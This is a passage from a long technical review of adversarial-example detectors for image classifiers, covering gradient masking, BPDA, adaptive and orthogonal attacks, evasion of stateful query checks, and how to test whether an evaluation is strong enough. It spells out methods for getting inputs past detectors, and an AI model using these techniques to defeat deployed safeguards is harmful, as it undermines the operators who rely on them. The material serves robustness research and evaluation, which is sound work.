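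An attacker who knows about the check can make the queries different enough to avoid a match. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) introduced OARS, a technique guided by the defence's refusals. It first probes the service to find how much random variation keeps two queries from matching, then builds that much into an existing attack. OARS raised the best attacks' success rate to almost 100% against all four such defences tested, including Blacklight, from near 0% against the strongest.

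Lee and colleagues used an even simpler method to get a modified Boundary Attack past Blacklight. Because a hash changes completely when its window changes, the attacker can alter one pixel in every window by one rounding step. The picture looks nearly the same, but its fingerprint no longer matches.

Lee and colleagues' own system uses coarser rounding with a secret random component. In 50,000 queries, OARS versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack never succeeded against its similarity check. But Lee and colleagues tried only 20 pictures per dataset, and zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The attacks may also have been weak, since they didn't beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10 and beat it only 35% and 55% of the time on ImageNet, far below the nearly 100% in the OARS paper. Lee and colleagues report no attack that tries to hide the drift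 in the scores, for example by mixing in similar queries whose answers the attacker ignores.

Query checks don't help against an attacker who doesn't need the queries. Someone with a copy of the classifier can run the attack offline and submit only the finished picture. An attacker without a copy can train a substitute model and hope that adversarial examples that fool it also fool the real classifier. Li and colleagues leave substitute-model attacks to other defences, such as adversarial training, on the grounds that these attacks succeed less often.

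## When misleading gradients hide the weakness

A defence can also score well because the attack used to test it doesn't work. Most attacks follow gradients, and some models have gradients that are zero, random or misleading even though adversarial examples lie close by. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it has made many published defences look stronger than they were. But it can't explain why a separate detector falls to chance on static AutoAttack, because AutoAttack never uses that detector's gradients.

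### Three forms of masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods held up against an attacker with full access to the model, but none offered a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the authors' term for masking that follows from the design of the defence. It takes three forms:

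- Shattered gradients don't exist or are wrong, for example because the model rounds its input or the calculation is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the model or its preprocessing is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

Attackers can work around each form of misleading gradient. For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the model unchanged to get its output, but replaces the step that shatters the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defense uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it uses a long chain of computation, the attacker may need BPDA or a change of variables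 that lets the gradient bypass the chain.

The table shows how accurate the seven defences were under these attacks. Datasets and budgets differ, and the figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the papers also proposed adding.

| Defence | Masking | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into ones and zeros) | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered | 0% |
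| LID | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (switches off units at random) | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the picture towards ones that a PixelCNN finds likely) | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (replaces the picture with a similar one from an image generator) | Vanishing | 55% |

Both of the defences that did not rely on masking used forms of adversarial training.

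Thermometer encoding shows how large the error can be. With ten levels, it turns 0.66 and every other pixel value between 0.6 and 0.7 into 1111110000. Its designers built an attack for these codes, which left a network without adversarial training 50% accurate at a budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 1% at about half that budget.

Many detectors contain similar components. Feature squeezing rounds colour values, KDBU switches off units at random, and the Dynamically Stable System repeats its calculation several times.

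### A flat score with a way past it

Suppose the input is a single number x. The attacker starts at 0.80 and can move up to 0.15 in either direction, and the classifier is wrong throughout this range, so only the detector stands in the way. One possible detector rounds x to one decimal place and rejects scores above 0.7. Another computes

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1000(x − 0.7)))

and rejects scores above 0.5.

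| x | Rounded score | Slope | Steep score | Slope as computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.8, rejected | 0 | 1, rejected | 0 |
| 0.77 | 0.8, rejected | 0 | 1, rejected | 0 |
| 0.74 | 0.7, accepted | 0 | 1, rejected | 0 |
| 0.69 | 0.7, accepted | 0 | 0.00005, accepted | 0.045 |

At 0.80 both slopes are zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow and doesn't move. A tester could easily conclude that the detector rejects every input within reach.

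BPDA gets around the rounding. The attacker still uses the rounded score to check for success, but computes the gradient as if there were no rounding, which gives a slope of 1. The attacker then lowers x in steps of 0.03 and gets past the detector at x = 0.74. For the steep score, the attacker can follow the gradient of the inner term 1000(x − 0.7), which has a slope of 1000 everywhere and is positive exactly when the detector rejects the input.

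### Whose gradients the attack uses

When a detector falls to chance on a static attack, it is usually for a reason already described, such as unusual confidence or a missing trace. Gradient masking inside the detector matters only when an attack tries to use the detector's gradients, and then it makes the detector look better than it is.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) treats a static test as a transfer attack. The attacker optimises the images against the classifier without its detector, then tries them on the complete system. If the images fool the classifier alone but not the complete system, the detector may be strong, or the attack may have had the wrong target.

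LID failed a static test, and the adaptive test it passed was misleading. Its designers tried to evade it by adding a LID term to the Carlini-Wagner objective, and the attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues point out that this attack could change the picture by any amount, so any failure meant that the search had got stuck. The gradient of the LID formula only takes account of the picture's current nearest neighbours, which change as the picture changes.

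Athalye and colleagues then made high-confidence adversarial examples against the classifier alone, with a budget of 0.015, which reduced its accuracy to 2%. LID accepted 97% of these images, compared with 98% of clean ones. Gradient masking explains why the adaptive attack failed, but it played no part in LID's near-chance result on this static attack.

A detector that forms part of the classifier is an exception. For example, DNR adds a rejection class to the classifier's outputs, so an attack on the complete model uses the detector's gradients. Pintor and colleagues retested DNR and one of the detectors from the defence "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", using 100 pictures for each. The original PGD attacks had failed on 75% of pictures for DNR and 77% for the other detector. These attacks did not rescale the gradient, which was often so small that the picture hardly changed. Correcting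 the attacks reduced the failure rates to 3% and 1%.

APGD with the cross-entropy loss did about as well, failing on 2% and 3%, but with the DLR loss it failed on 20% and 68%. DLR divides by a difference between class scores, and DNR gives nearly equal scores to all classes when an input is unlike its training data, so the loss breaks down. A loss that works well on ordinary classifiers can therefore fail on a model with a built-in detector.

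### When the classifier's gradients are poor

Gradient masking in the classifier can affect a static detector test by changing which adversarial pictures the test contains. Croce and Hein tested a network by Pang and colleagues that classified 93.52% of pictures correctly when they were clean and 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy. That attack therefore fooled the network on only about 4% of the pictures it had classified correctly, whereas targeted APGD and FAB each reduced its accuracy to 0%.

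If a detector protected this network, a PGD test might evaluate it on only a few pictures that are unusually easy to attack. AutoAttack would produce adversarial versions of nearly all the test pictures, mostly through targeted APGD. The detector's AUROC could differ sharply between the two tests just because they used different pictures.

Failed attacks can also distort the score. Pintor and colleagues note that AutoAttack returns the original picture when it finds no adversarial example. If the tester keeps these pictures and labels them adversarial, the detector has to tell clean pictures from clean pictures, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 on that part of the test. Suppose the attack succeeds on 40% of pictures and the detector ranks all of those above every clean picture. The result is

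0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

Even a perfect detector would look mediocre if failed attacks were included, and its AUROC would be exactly 0.5 if every attack failed. Long and colleagues avoided this by keeping only successful attacks. Both problems are probably rare in detector papers, since most of these papers use undefended classifiers.

### How AutoAttack exposes masking in classifiers

AutoAttack deals with several common causes of attack failure, including PGD's fixed step size, which can make the attack stall if chosen poorly. Croce and Hein compared six versions of PGD with APGD, which sets its step size automatically, on 43 models using the cross-entropy loss. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Many of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, where PGD did best with a very large step of 2ε. Croce and Hein think PGD with such large steps works like an informed random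 search.

The DLR loss is designed to work even when a network's logits are large. For a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero, and PGD achieved very little. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective. Pintor and colleagues found an even clearer case in defensive distillation, an early defence that pushes a network's outputs towards extreme values. The defended network was 99% accurate against APGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 0% accurate when APGD used the DLR loss.

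Square doesn't use gradients, which mattered against a network by Xiao and colleagues. The network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps when the set of largest activations changes. FAB didn't fool it on any additional pictures, but Square reduced its accuracy to 20.44%.

The table shows these networks, the hardened network of Carmon and colleagues, and a network by Chan and colleagues on which FAB and Square did badly. All figures are percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

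| Network | Original paper | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Atzmon | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0 | 0 | 35.82 | 0 |
| Chan | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the 49 deterministic models in the 2020 study, and by more than 30 for eight. The next table shows how often each of the four attacks alone gave a lower accuracy than the original paper, and the largest gap between that attack and the best of the four on any model.

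| Attack | Beat the reported result | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
| FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

The figure for Square is too low. The paper's appendix includes another network whose accuracy was 88.55% under Square and 0.01% under targeted APGD. On MNIST, however, Square did best most often, and it beat the reported result for all nine models.

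For randomised classifiers, Croce and Hein used a modified AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients at each APGD step. All nine such models they tested were less accurate under this attack than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

Even so, AutoAttack doesn't find every weakness. With twice the usual number of queries and ten restarts, Square reduced the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' network to 8.0% on 500 pictures, less than half the accuracy it had under AutoAttack. Gradient masking is also still a problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review that comes with a testing tool, cites evidence of it in TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, under certain training settings. The review also describes inflated results for defences that clean pictures with a diffusion model, partly because the tests computed the gradients wrongly.

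### What the warning signs prove

Researchers still use the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) follows their guidelines to check a new defence, and also cites the defence's steady accuracy lead over the baseline at different attack strengths as evidence against masking. This is weak evidence, because masking that hindered the attack equally at every strength would produce the same lead.

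**When a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one**, the gradient-based attack has missed adversarial examples. The cause may be gradient masking, but it could also be a bad step size or too few steps. Adversarial examples transferred from another model can reveal the same failure. They reduced an adversarially trained thermometer network to 67% accuracy, when its designers had reported 80% under their own gradient attack. Random sampling can reveal it too, if 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget include an adversarial example that the gradient attack missed. RobustBench flags a result when the gradient-free Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks. The absence of a flag proves little, because a search without gradients may need far more queries than the test allows.

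**Success doesn't rise with the budget.** A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one permits, so a good attack can't do worse with it. With no limit, the attacker could turn the picture into one of another class, so any success rate below 100% proves that the attack is failing. Pintor and colleagues ran unlimited APGD attacks on five well-known robust networks, and the attacks failed on two to five of the ten pictures tried on each. They conclude that the published accuracies are unreliable. The failures show that the attacks get stuck, but not how far off the accuracy at 8/255 is. On one of the five networks, from Carmon and colleagues, Square by itself did worse than APGD, so the first warning sign was absent.

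An iterative attack can reach any point that a single step can, so if FGSM fools the classifier more often than PGD at the same budget, PGD is stuck or badly tuned. This comparison needs care, as stochastic activation pruning shows. Its designers tested only a single step, and even many steps might not have helped if they had used one random draw per gradient. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws per step and reduced the defense's accuracy to 0%.

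**The gradient is zero or close to it.** An exact zero gives the attack no direction to follow from that point with that loss, but an adversarial example may still be nearby, as the rounded score showed. A tiny gradient is less serious, because the usual ℓ∞ version of PGD uses only its sign. A large gradient can still be useless, so Pintor and colleagues also measure the loss at 100 random points very close to the picture. If the loss differs by 10% or more on average, they treat the gradient as unreliable.

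These signs concern whether an attack achieves its own goal, so they don't apply directly to static detection scores. Lorenz and colleagues found more undetected successes at a budget of 2/255 than at 8/255, but this isn't evidence of masking, because AutoAttack was not optimized to evade the detector. An adaptive attack with the larger budget could always use the smaller change, so a drop in its undetected success at that budget would be a warning sign of masking.

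### A detector with a replaced gradient

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) accounted for masking when they tested their detector in *A Few Large Shifts*. The detector combines two scores. One measures how poorly small networks reconstruct the classifier's earlier layers from its last one. The other measures how much the prediction changes when the picture is slightly altered, relative to the change in the classifier's features.

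To put the two on the same scale, the detector ranks each score among the scores of clean pictures. This creates a staircase much like the rounded score above. The rank is flat between one clean score and the next, and also beyond the highest clean score, where many adversarial pictures are likely to be. Yun and colleagues used BPDA to get around this. Their attack computes the exact ranks but replaces the staircase with a straight line when it needs a gradient. With these replacement gradients, the attack did considerable damage to the detector.

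They also checked whether fooling the classifier conflicts with evading the detector. For 1,000 successful PGD pictures, they compared the direction that makes the classifier more wrong with the direction that lowers the reconstruction score. The median cosine similarity was −0.76, where −1 means exactly opposite directions, and it was negative for 99.8% of the pictures. On clean pictures the median was −0.03. The conflict may well make the detector harder to evade, but the measurement can't rule out masking, because cosine similarity ignores gradient length and doesn't show whether a longer search could get around the conflict.

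They explicitly checked for gradient masking with SimBA, an attack that needs no gradients. With 1,000 queries per picture, SimBA reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 5.54%, while the classifier and detector together withstood 97.62% of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate. But SimBA queried only the classifier, which showed no sign of masking, since PGD had already reduced its accuracy to 0%. SimBA couldn't reveal masking in the detector because it never queried it. To test the detector, a gradient-free attack would have to query the complete system and use the detector's score, or at least its decisions, to choose the next change.

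## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Yun and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.9999 against static AutoAttack with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. When they used an attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector, it succeeded on 77% to 79% of the images at a 5% false positive rate. AutoAttack targets only the classifier, so a high AUROC shows that the detector can recognize the images AutoAttack finds, but other images within the same perturbation budget may fool both the classifier and the detector.

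### One input that meets every condition

To find out, the tester has to search for a single input x′ that satisfies three conditions:

f(x′) ≠ y, s(x′) ≤ τ, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f gives the classifier's label, y is the correct label, s is the detector's score, τ is its threshold and ε is the perturbation budget. One input has to meet all three conditions, so testing the classifier and the detector separately is not enough. If a paper reports the classifier's accuracy under one attack and the detection rate under another, a reader can't work out how often an image would get past both.

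Yun and colleagues report the robust accuracy of the classifier and detector together. This is the share of pictures classified correctly before the attack for which the attack finds no input that both fools the classifier and passes the detector. The true figure may be lower, but not higher, because a better search might succeed where this one failed.

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains why this search is harder than an attack on a classifier alone. Without a detector, PGD has only the classifier's loss to optimise, because it can stay within the budget by moving the point back inside it after each step. A detector adds a condition as complicated as the classifier's, and there is no simple way to move a point back into the region that the detector accepts.

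### Combining the two goals

The usual approach is a joint loss, which adds the detector's score, weighted by λ, to the classifier's part of the objective. The invented example below shows how this can fail. The classifier gap is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, and the detector gap is the amount by which the detector's score exceeds the threshold. An attack succeeds only if both gaps are negative.

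| Candidate | Classifier gap | Detector gap | Outcome | Sum with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | 1 | Detector rejects it | −5 |
| B | −1 | −1 | Attack succeeds | −2 |
| C | 1 | −5 | Classifier gets it right | −4 |

A search for the lowest sum ends at A and fails, although B would have worked. Changing the weight λ doesn't help, because B has a lower sum than A only if λ is above 2.5, and a lower sum than C only if λ is below 0.5.

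Bryniarski and colleagues call this problem perturbation waste. The attack uses its perturbation budget on a goal it has already reached while the other goal remains unmet. They add that the best weight may change during the search, so a weight that works well in the last steps could make the first ones fail.

An attacker can instead switch between the goals, working only on one that is still unmet. In the example, A and C are each one unit short and B has no shortfall, so B is best. But steps towards one goal often undo progress on the other. Bryniarski and colleagues' second method, Orthogonal PGD, removes from each step the part that would directly affect the other goal. The remaining step is usually large enough to be useful. At the median cosine of −0.76 that Yun and colleagues measured between the two directions, it keeps 65% of its original length.

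Bryniarski and colleagues tried both methods on four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- The honeypot defence plants weaknesses in the classifier on purpose and flags pictures whose activations match them.
- DLA trains a second network on the activations of the classifier's dense layers.
- SID compares the classifier with a second one that sees a transformed version of the picture.
- SPAM uses statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels, a technique for finding messages hidden in images.

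Every attack had to produce a particular wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class. The table gives the better of the two methods for each detector except SPAM, on which Bryniarski and colleagues ran only the orthogonal one.

| Detector | Success implied by its own paper, ε = 0.01 | New attack, ε = 0.01 | New attack, ε = 0.031 | The same, with half of clean pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
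| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| DLA | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| SID | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| SPAM | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The first three result columns use a 5% false positive rate where one applies, and 0.031 is about 8/255. Even a detector that rejected half of all clean pictures would have missed most of the attacks. The honeypot defence had an AUROC of 0.994 on FGSM but below 0.5 on the new attack, so the static result was a poor guide to how it would perform against an attacker who knows the detector.

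The SPAM result is slightly weaker evidence than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the detector with a small neural network in place of the original classifier. Their attack refuted the claim that the pixel statistics are reliable.

Neither method was always better. On DLA at the smaller budget, switching between goals succeeded 83% of the time, and Orthogonal PGD only 37%. A tester who had run only Orthogonal PGD would have thought DLA much stronger than it is. Bryniarski and colleagues discourage others from applying their attack blindly, and say it may not suit the next detector.

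### Ten detectors from 2016 and 2017

This kind of testing goes back to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked ten detection methods from seven papers. They considered attackers with zero, limited and perfect knowledge of the detector, and tested them in an order that saves work. If the zero-knowledge attacker already evades the detector, no stronger attack is needed. If the perfect-knowledge attacker fails, one who knows less should fail too. The limited-knowledge test is therefore useful only when the zero-knowledge attacker fails and the perfect-knowledge attacker succeeds.

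They used attacks that looked for the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong class, so they could also measure how much larger that change had to be to evade the detector. PCA in the table stands for principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

| Family | Detector | Attack that ignores it | Attack designed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second network | Extra class for adversarial pictures | 98.5% caught on MNIST | Always succeeds, change 10% larger |
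| Second network | Separate network that reads the picture | 98% caught on MNIST | Always succeeds, change 13% larger |
| Second network | Network that reads inner layers | 81% caught on CIFAR-10, 28% of clean pictures rejected | Succeeds, change 34% larger |
| PCA | Components of the picture | Visible difference on MNIST, none on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds |
| PCA | Classifier that sees only the main components | No separate test | Needs a smaller change than on an ordinary convolutional network |
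| PCA | Components of inner layers | 62% caught on MNIST, 37% of clean pictures rejected | Not needed |
| Distribution test | Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of pictures | No difference found | Not needed |
| Distribution test | Kernel density, which measures closeness to training pictures | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST, change 86% larger |
| Normalisation | Dropout uncertainty | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, change 80% larger on MNIST and about five times larger on CIFAR-10 |
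| Normalisation | Blurring before classification | Undoes 80% of low-confidence attacks | Succeeds, change no larger |

The detectors that use a second network were the least effective family against an attack designed to evade them. Carlini and Wagner think this is natural, since an attacker who can fool one network can usually fool two.

The PCA detector relied on a quirk of MNIST, where the pixels around the border of an image are almost always exactly zero and ordinary attacks change them. An attacker who knows this can leave those pixels unchanged, and CIFAR-10 images have no such border.

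The kernel density detector failed on CIFAR-10 even when the attacker did not try to evade it. In 80% of cases the adversarial picture had a higher density score than the picture it came from, so by that measure it was more normal than the original.

The first adaptive attack on the dropout detector failed. Carlini and Wagner added the detector's uncertainty score to the attack's objective, as they had done for other detectors, but it still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that the detector resisted an adaptive attack fairly well.

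The uncertainty score comes from class probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude from one input to the next, so no constant weight balanced it against the other terms in the attack's objective. The revised attack left the score out and searched for images that many randomly thinned copies of the network would all mislabel in the same way. When the copies agree, the uncertainty is automatically low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector.

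Attacks often succeeded without access to the trained detector. On MNIST, examples made with the attacker's own copy of the network, trained on different data, fooled the real system 90% of the time. Making the perturbation 15% larger raised this to 98%.

### Thirteen defences with better tests

By 2020 most new defences came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues checked whether these tests were good enough, using thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Three of the thirteen papers had no real adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences to well below the original claims, though not always to zero.

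Four of the thirteen defenses are detectors, and a fifth, the generative classifier, includes a step that rejects unusual inputs. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | What it checks | Problem with the original attack | Result of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Odds are Odd | Whether random noise changes the logits in an unusual way | Its examples were either more or less stable under noise than clean pictures | Accuracy 0% |
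| Generative classifier | Whether the class scores look unusual | It optimised four loss terms when only one mattered | Accuracy 1% |
| Temporal Dependency (speech) | Whether the first half of a recording gives the same words alone and in context | It set the wrong target for the first half | 100% success |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | Whether a detector for the predicted class accepts the input | It tried to fool the detectors for every class | Accuracy 11%, down from 30% |
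| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Whether the label survives noise and how far away the nearest adversarial example is | It combined four terms, two of which had no usable gradient | Accuracy below 1% |

The attack on the speech detector needed only slightly larger changes to the recordings. The median largest change to a recording rose from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 levels. In the original test of this detector, the attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the change, which was an obvious warning that the test was unreliable.

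No single attack would have exposed all of these errors. For three of the five detectors, Tramèr and colleagues either made the adversarial input resemble clean inputs in the quantity the detector measures, or searched directly for inputs with the properties it treats as normal. Neither method would have corrected the mistaken target in the speech attack. Outside detection, little more than larger steps, more steps and several restarts lowered the accuracy of one group of networks from 48% to 7%. Another defence made the classifier's output vary so erratically that the attack first had to smooth it.

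Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A fixed list of attacks is therefore only a sanity check, even if each attack was originally adapted to a particular defence. They also found AutoAttack incomplete on classifiers. Croce and Hein had run it on four of the defences that Tramèr's group studied, and on two it succeeded only partly, while the hand-made attack succeeded completely. AutoAttack can't be applied directly to detectors.

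Their own attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Simplicity helps in practice because each extra term in an attack can break without anyone noticing, even though a complicated attack is tempting because it looks thorough.

Tramèr and colleagues picked defences to illustrate different ideas, so thirteen failures out of thirteen shouldn't be read as a measured failure rate. But they didn't drop any defences after seeing the results, and in all but one case the original authors acknowledged that the attacks worked.

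### Results from 2025 and 2026

Detector papers now often include an attack on the combined system, and the results are far lower than under static attacks. Yun and colleagues' detector had a standalone robust accuracy of 20.7% to 23.4% at a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate. Accuracy fell slightly each time they gave evasion more weight in the joint loss, so a larger weight than they tried might have lowered it further. Results at the largest weight varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 8 points over five runs.

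Although Orthogonal PGD is a specialised attack, it did less damage to this detector than the plain joint loss, leaving 33.7% robust accuracy at the same settings. Against DLA, it had also been weaker than switching. BEYOND, a detector that compares a picture with altered copies of itself, kept only 13.8% under Orthogonal PGD. With the smaller budget of 0.01, BEYOND did better, keeping 88.4% compared with 75.4% for the detector from Yun and colleagues.

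In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained their detector on adaptive attacks from the start. A second network, the verifier, begins as a copy of the classifier. They train it to give the original labels to pictures that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier. In use, the detector rejects a picture when the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's answer.

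The table shows results for attacks on both networks. The share accepted includes only attacks that fooled the classifier. The thresholds reject about 5% of clean pictures.

| Dataset | AUROC, joint PGD (ℓ∞ 8/255) | Accepted | AUROC, joint ℓ2 attack (3.0) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 57% | 0.65 | 96% |
| SVHN | 0.81 | 57% | 0.72 | 95% |
| STL-10 | 0.80 | 51% | 0.88 | 38% |

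More than half of the attacks in the first test evaded the detector, although its AUROC was near 0.8, because the scores of clean and adversarial inputs overlap most where the threshold has to be.

The results in the ℓ2 column may partly reflect a failure to generalise to a new type of limit, but the ℓ2 attack could also be changing the picture more. A budget of 3.0 is generous for CIFAR-10, where the 8/255 limit caps the Euclidean length of a change at about 1.74. STL-10 pictures are originally three times as wide and high. If the test kept that size, 3.0 is a much tighter limit for them, which would explain why the verifier did better there.

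Nearly all of the resistance came from adaptive training. In a CIFAR-10 comparison, removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.01 and raised the share of accepted attacks from 54% to 99.8%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also directly attacked four older kinds of score, including the classifier's confidence and a Mahalanobis distance, and between 97% and 100% of those attacks passed. The AUROC was below 0.1 in nine of the twelve combinations of score and dataset. In those cases, adversarial pictures usually scored as more normal than clean ones.

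Given this, *GraphRectify*, another paper by the same two researchers (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), is puzzling. It reuses a detector after the owner has replaced the classifier the detector was built for. The detector turns activations from four layers into a small graph, and extra modules translate the new classifier's activations into the form the old detector takes as input. Under four attacks that target the classifier and the detector together, the mean AUROC was 0.877, and detection accuracy at the fixed threshold was 71%.

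GraphRectify's detector was trained only on attacks against the classifier. In *Learning to Verify*, detectors without adaptive training collapsed under joint attacks on the classifier and detector. One of those detectors, which reads activations as GraphRectify's does, had an AUROC of 0.03 on CIFAR-10. GraphRectify may have a much better signal, but its test may also have been too easy. All its attacks gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. Single-step FGSM reduced AUROC the most, to 0.836, while a 100-step attack left it at 0.912.

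More steps should help an attack that is working properly. One likely explanation is perturbation waste, in which the cross-entropy loss keeps rising after the classifier is already wrong and can outweigh the detector's term. The comparison isn't conclusive, since FGSM may fool the classifier less often and we can't tell from the AUROC which pictures fooled it. Still, 0.877 is best read as a result for these particular attacks.

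Some recent work tests batches of pictures instead of single ones. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a window of recent queries with a set of clean pictures, as the MMD detector did in 2017. Newer MMD tests use the classifier's features and work better, but they need many pictures. One flagged 91% of adversarial batches of 100 but only 59% of batches of 20. USAD also measures how widely the features spread and how they react to random noise. Zhou and colleagues report near-certain detection with batches of ten at a budget of 4/255, and say that the method withstands an adaptive attack. Such a test can flag a batch but doesn't identify the adversarial picture in it. An attacker who needs only one success could also hide one adversarial picture among many ordinary ones.

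### Raising the attacker's cost

Detector builders can argue that a detector is worth having if it makes attacks harder, even if it can't stop them all, and the test results give this some support. The dropout detector forced attackers on CIFAR-10 to make changes about five times larger. On MNIST, the change needed to get past the kernel density detector was becoming visible to people. At a budget of 0.01, BEYOND and the detector by Yun and colleagues stopped most Orthogonal PGD attacks. Many real attackers will also know less about the system than the attackers in these tests.

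Evading a detector can weaken the attack. *SpaNN* (2025) detects adversarial patches, small regions that an attacker may change as much as they like. In its tests, making the patches harder to detect reduced their effect on the classifier faster than it reduced the detector's ability to find them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) similarly argues that an attack using repeated queries needs so much noise to get past its similarity check that the attack no longer serves its purpose.

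Each of these estimates of how hard evasion is comes from a particular attack, and better attacks have repeatedly made evasion easier. Within one paper, the share of adaptive examples that the dropout detector caught fell from 60% to 2%. The SpaNN paper also tested its attack, which was tuned only against SpaNN, on rival detectors. Two of them, Jedi and Themis, did much worse than in the adaptive tests in their own papers.

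Even a real increase in cost may not matter. A change five times larger on CIFAR-10 was still imperceptible. Bryniarski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attacks took a few minutes on one graphics processor, and once someone has designed an attack, others can reuse it. An attacker may also be able to try again. If 57% of attempts pass and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three passes is

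1 − 0.43³ = 0.92

Attempts on the same picture probably aren't independent, since some pictures are harder to attack than others, but many attackers can choose another picture or another wrong label. Partial resistance is worth more when a failed attempt has consequences, such as the service closing the account or a person investigating.

A detector also wrongly rejects some clean pictures. At a 5% false positive rate, a service that receives a million clean pictures a day rejects 50,000 of them. Yun and colleagues' detector could raise its robust accuracy to between 69% and 75%, but only by rejecting half of all clean pictures. On current figures, a standalone detector is a modest obstacle to an attacker who knows how it works. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defence of any kind that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for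 deployed systems that handle several kinds of input.

Yun and colleagues report the best result for a detector, a robust accuracy of about 93% at a 5% false positive rate, after putting it in front of an adversarially trained classifier. The two defences could well reinforce each other, because an attacker who needs most of the allowed perturbation to fool the classifier has little left for evading the detector. But AutoAttack alone succeeds on 32% to 42% of pictures against the strong robust classifiers that Melis and colleagues tested. If this classifier is similar, the detector would have to stop about four in five of the attacks that fool the classifier, whereas on its own it stopped about one in five. A gain that large calls for a check that the attack could have found an input that gets past both defences if one existed. Yun and colleagues list stronger attacks on the detector and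 repeated restarts as future work.

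## Checking that the test is strong enough

When an attack fails to get past a detector, either no suitable input exists within the budget or the attack failed to find one. A results table doesn't show which. The 93% that Yun and colleagues report for their detector and hardened classifier could come from a strong defence, a weak attack or both.

The warning signs of gradient masking can show that an attack is failing, but an attack can also fail without them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more direct check, which is to plant an adversarial example in the model and see whether the attack finds it.

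### Planting an adversarial example

The test builds a new classifier for each test picture. It keeps every layer of the original network except the last, so anything in those layers that hinders an attack is still there. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a budget of 8/255, the usual steps are:

1. Draw 999 random pictures around the original, all slightly inside the budget.
2. Draw one more picture exactly at the limit, by moving every value up or down by the full 8/255.
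3. Train a new last layer that puts the original and the 999 pictures in one class and the picture at the limit in another.
4. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, and skip the picture if it doesn't.
5. Run the attack from the defence's own paper on the new classifier, starting from the original picture.

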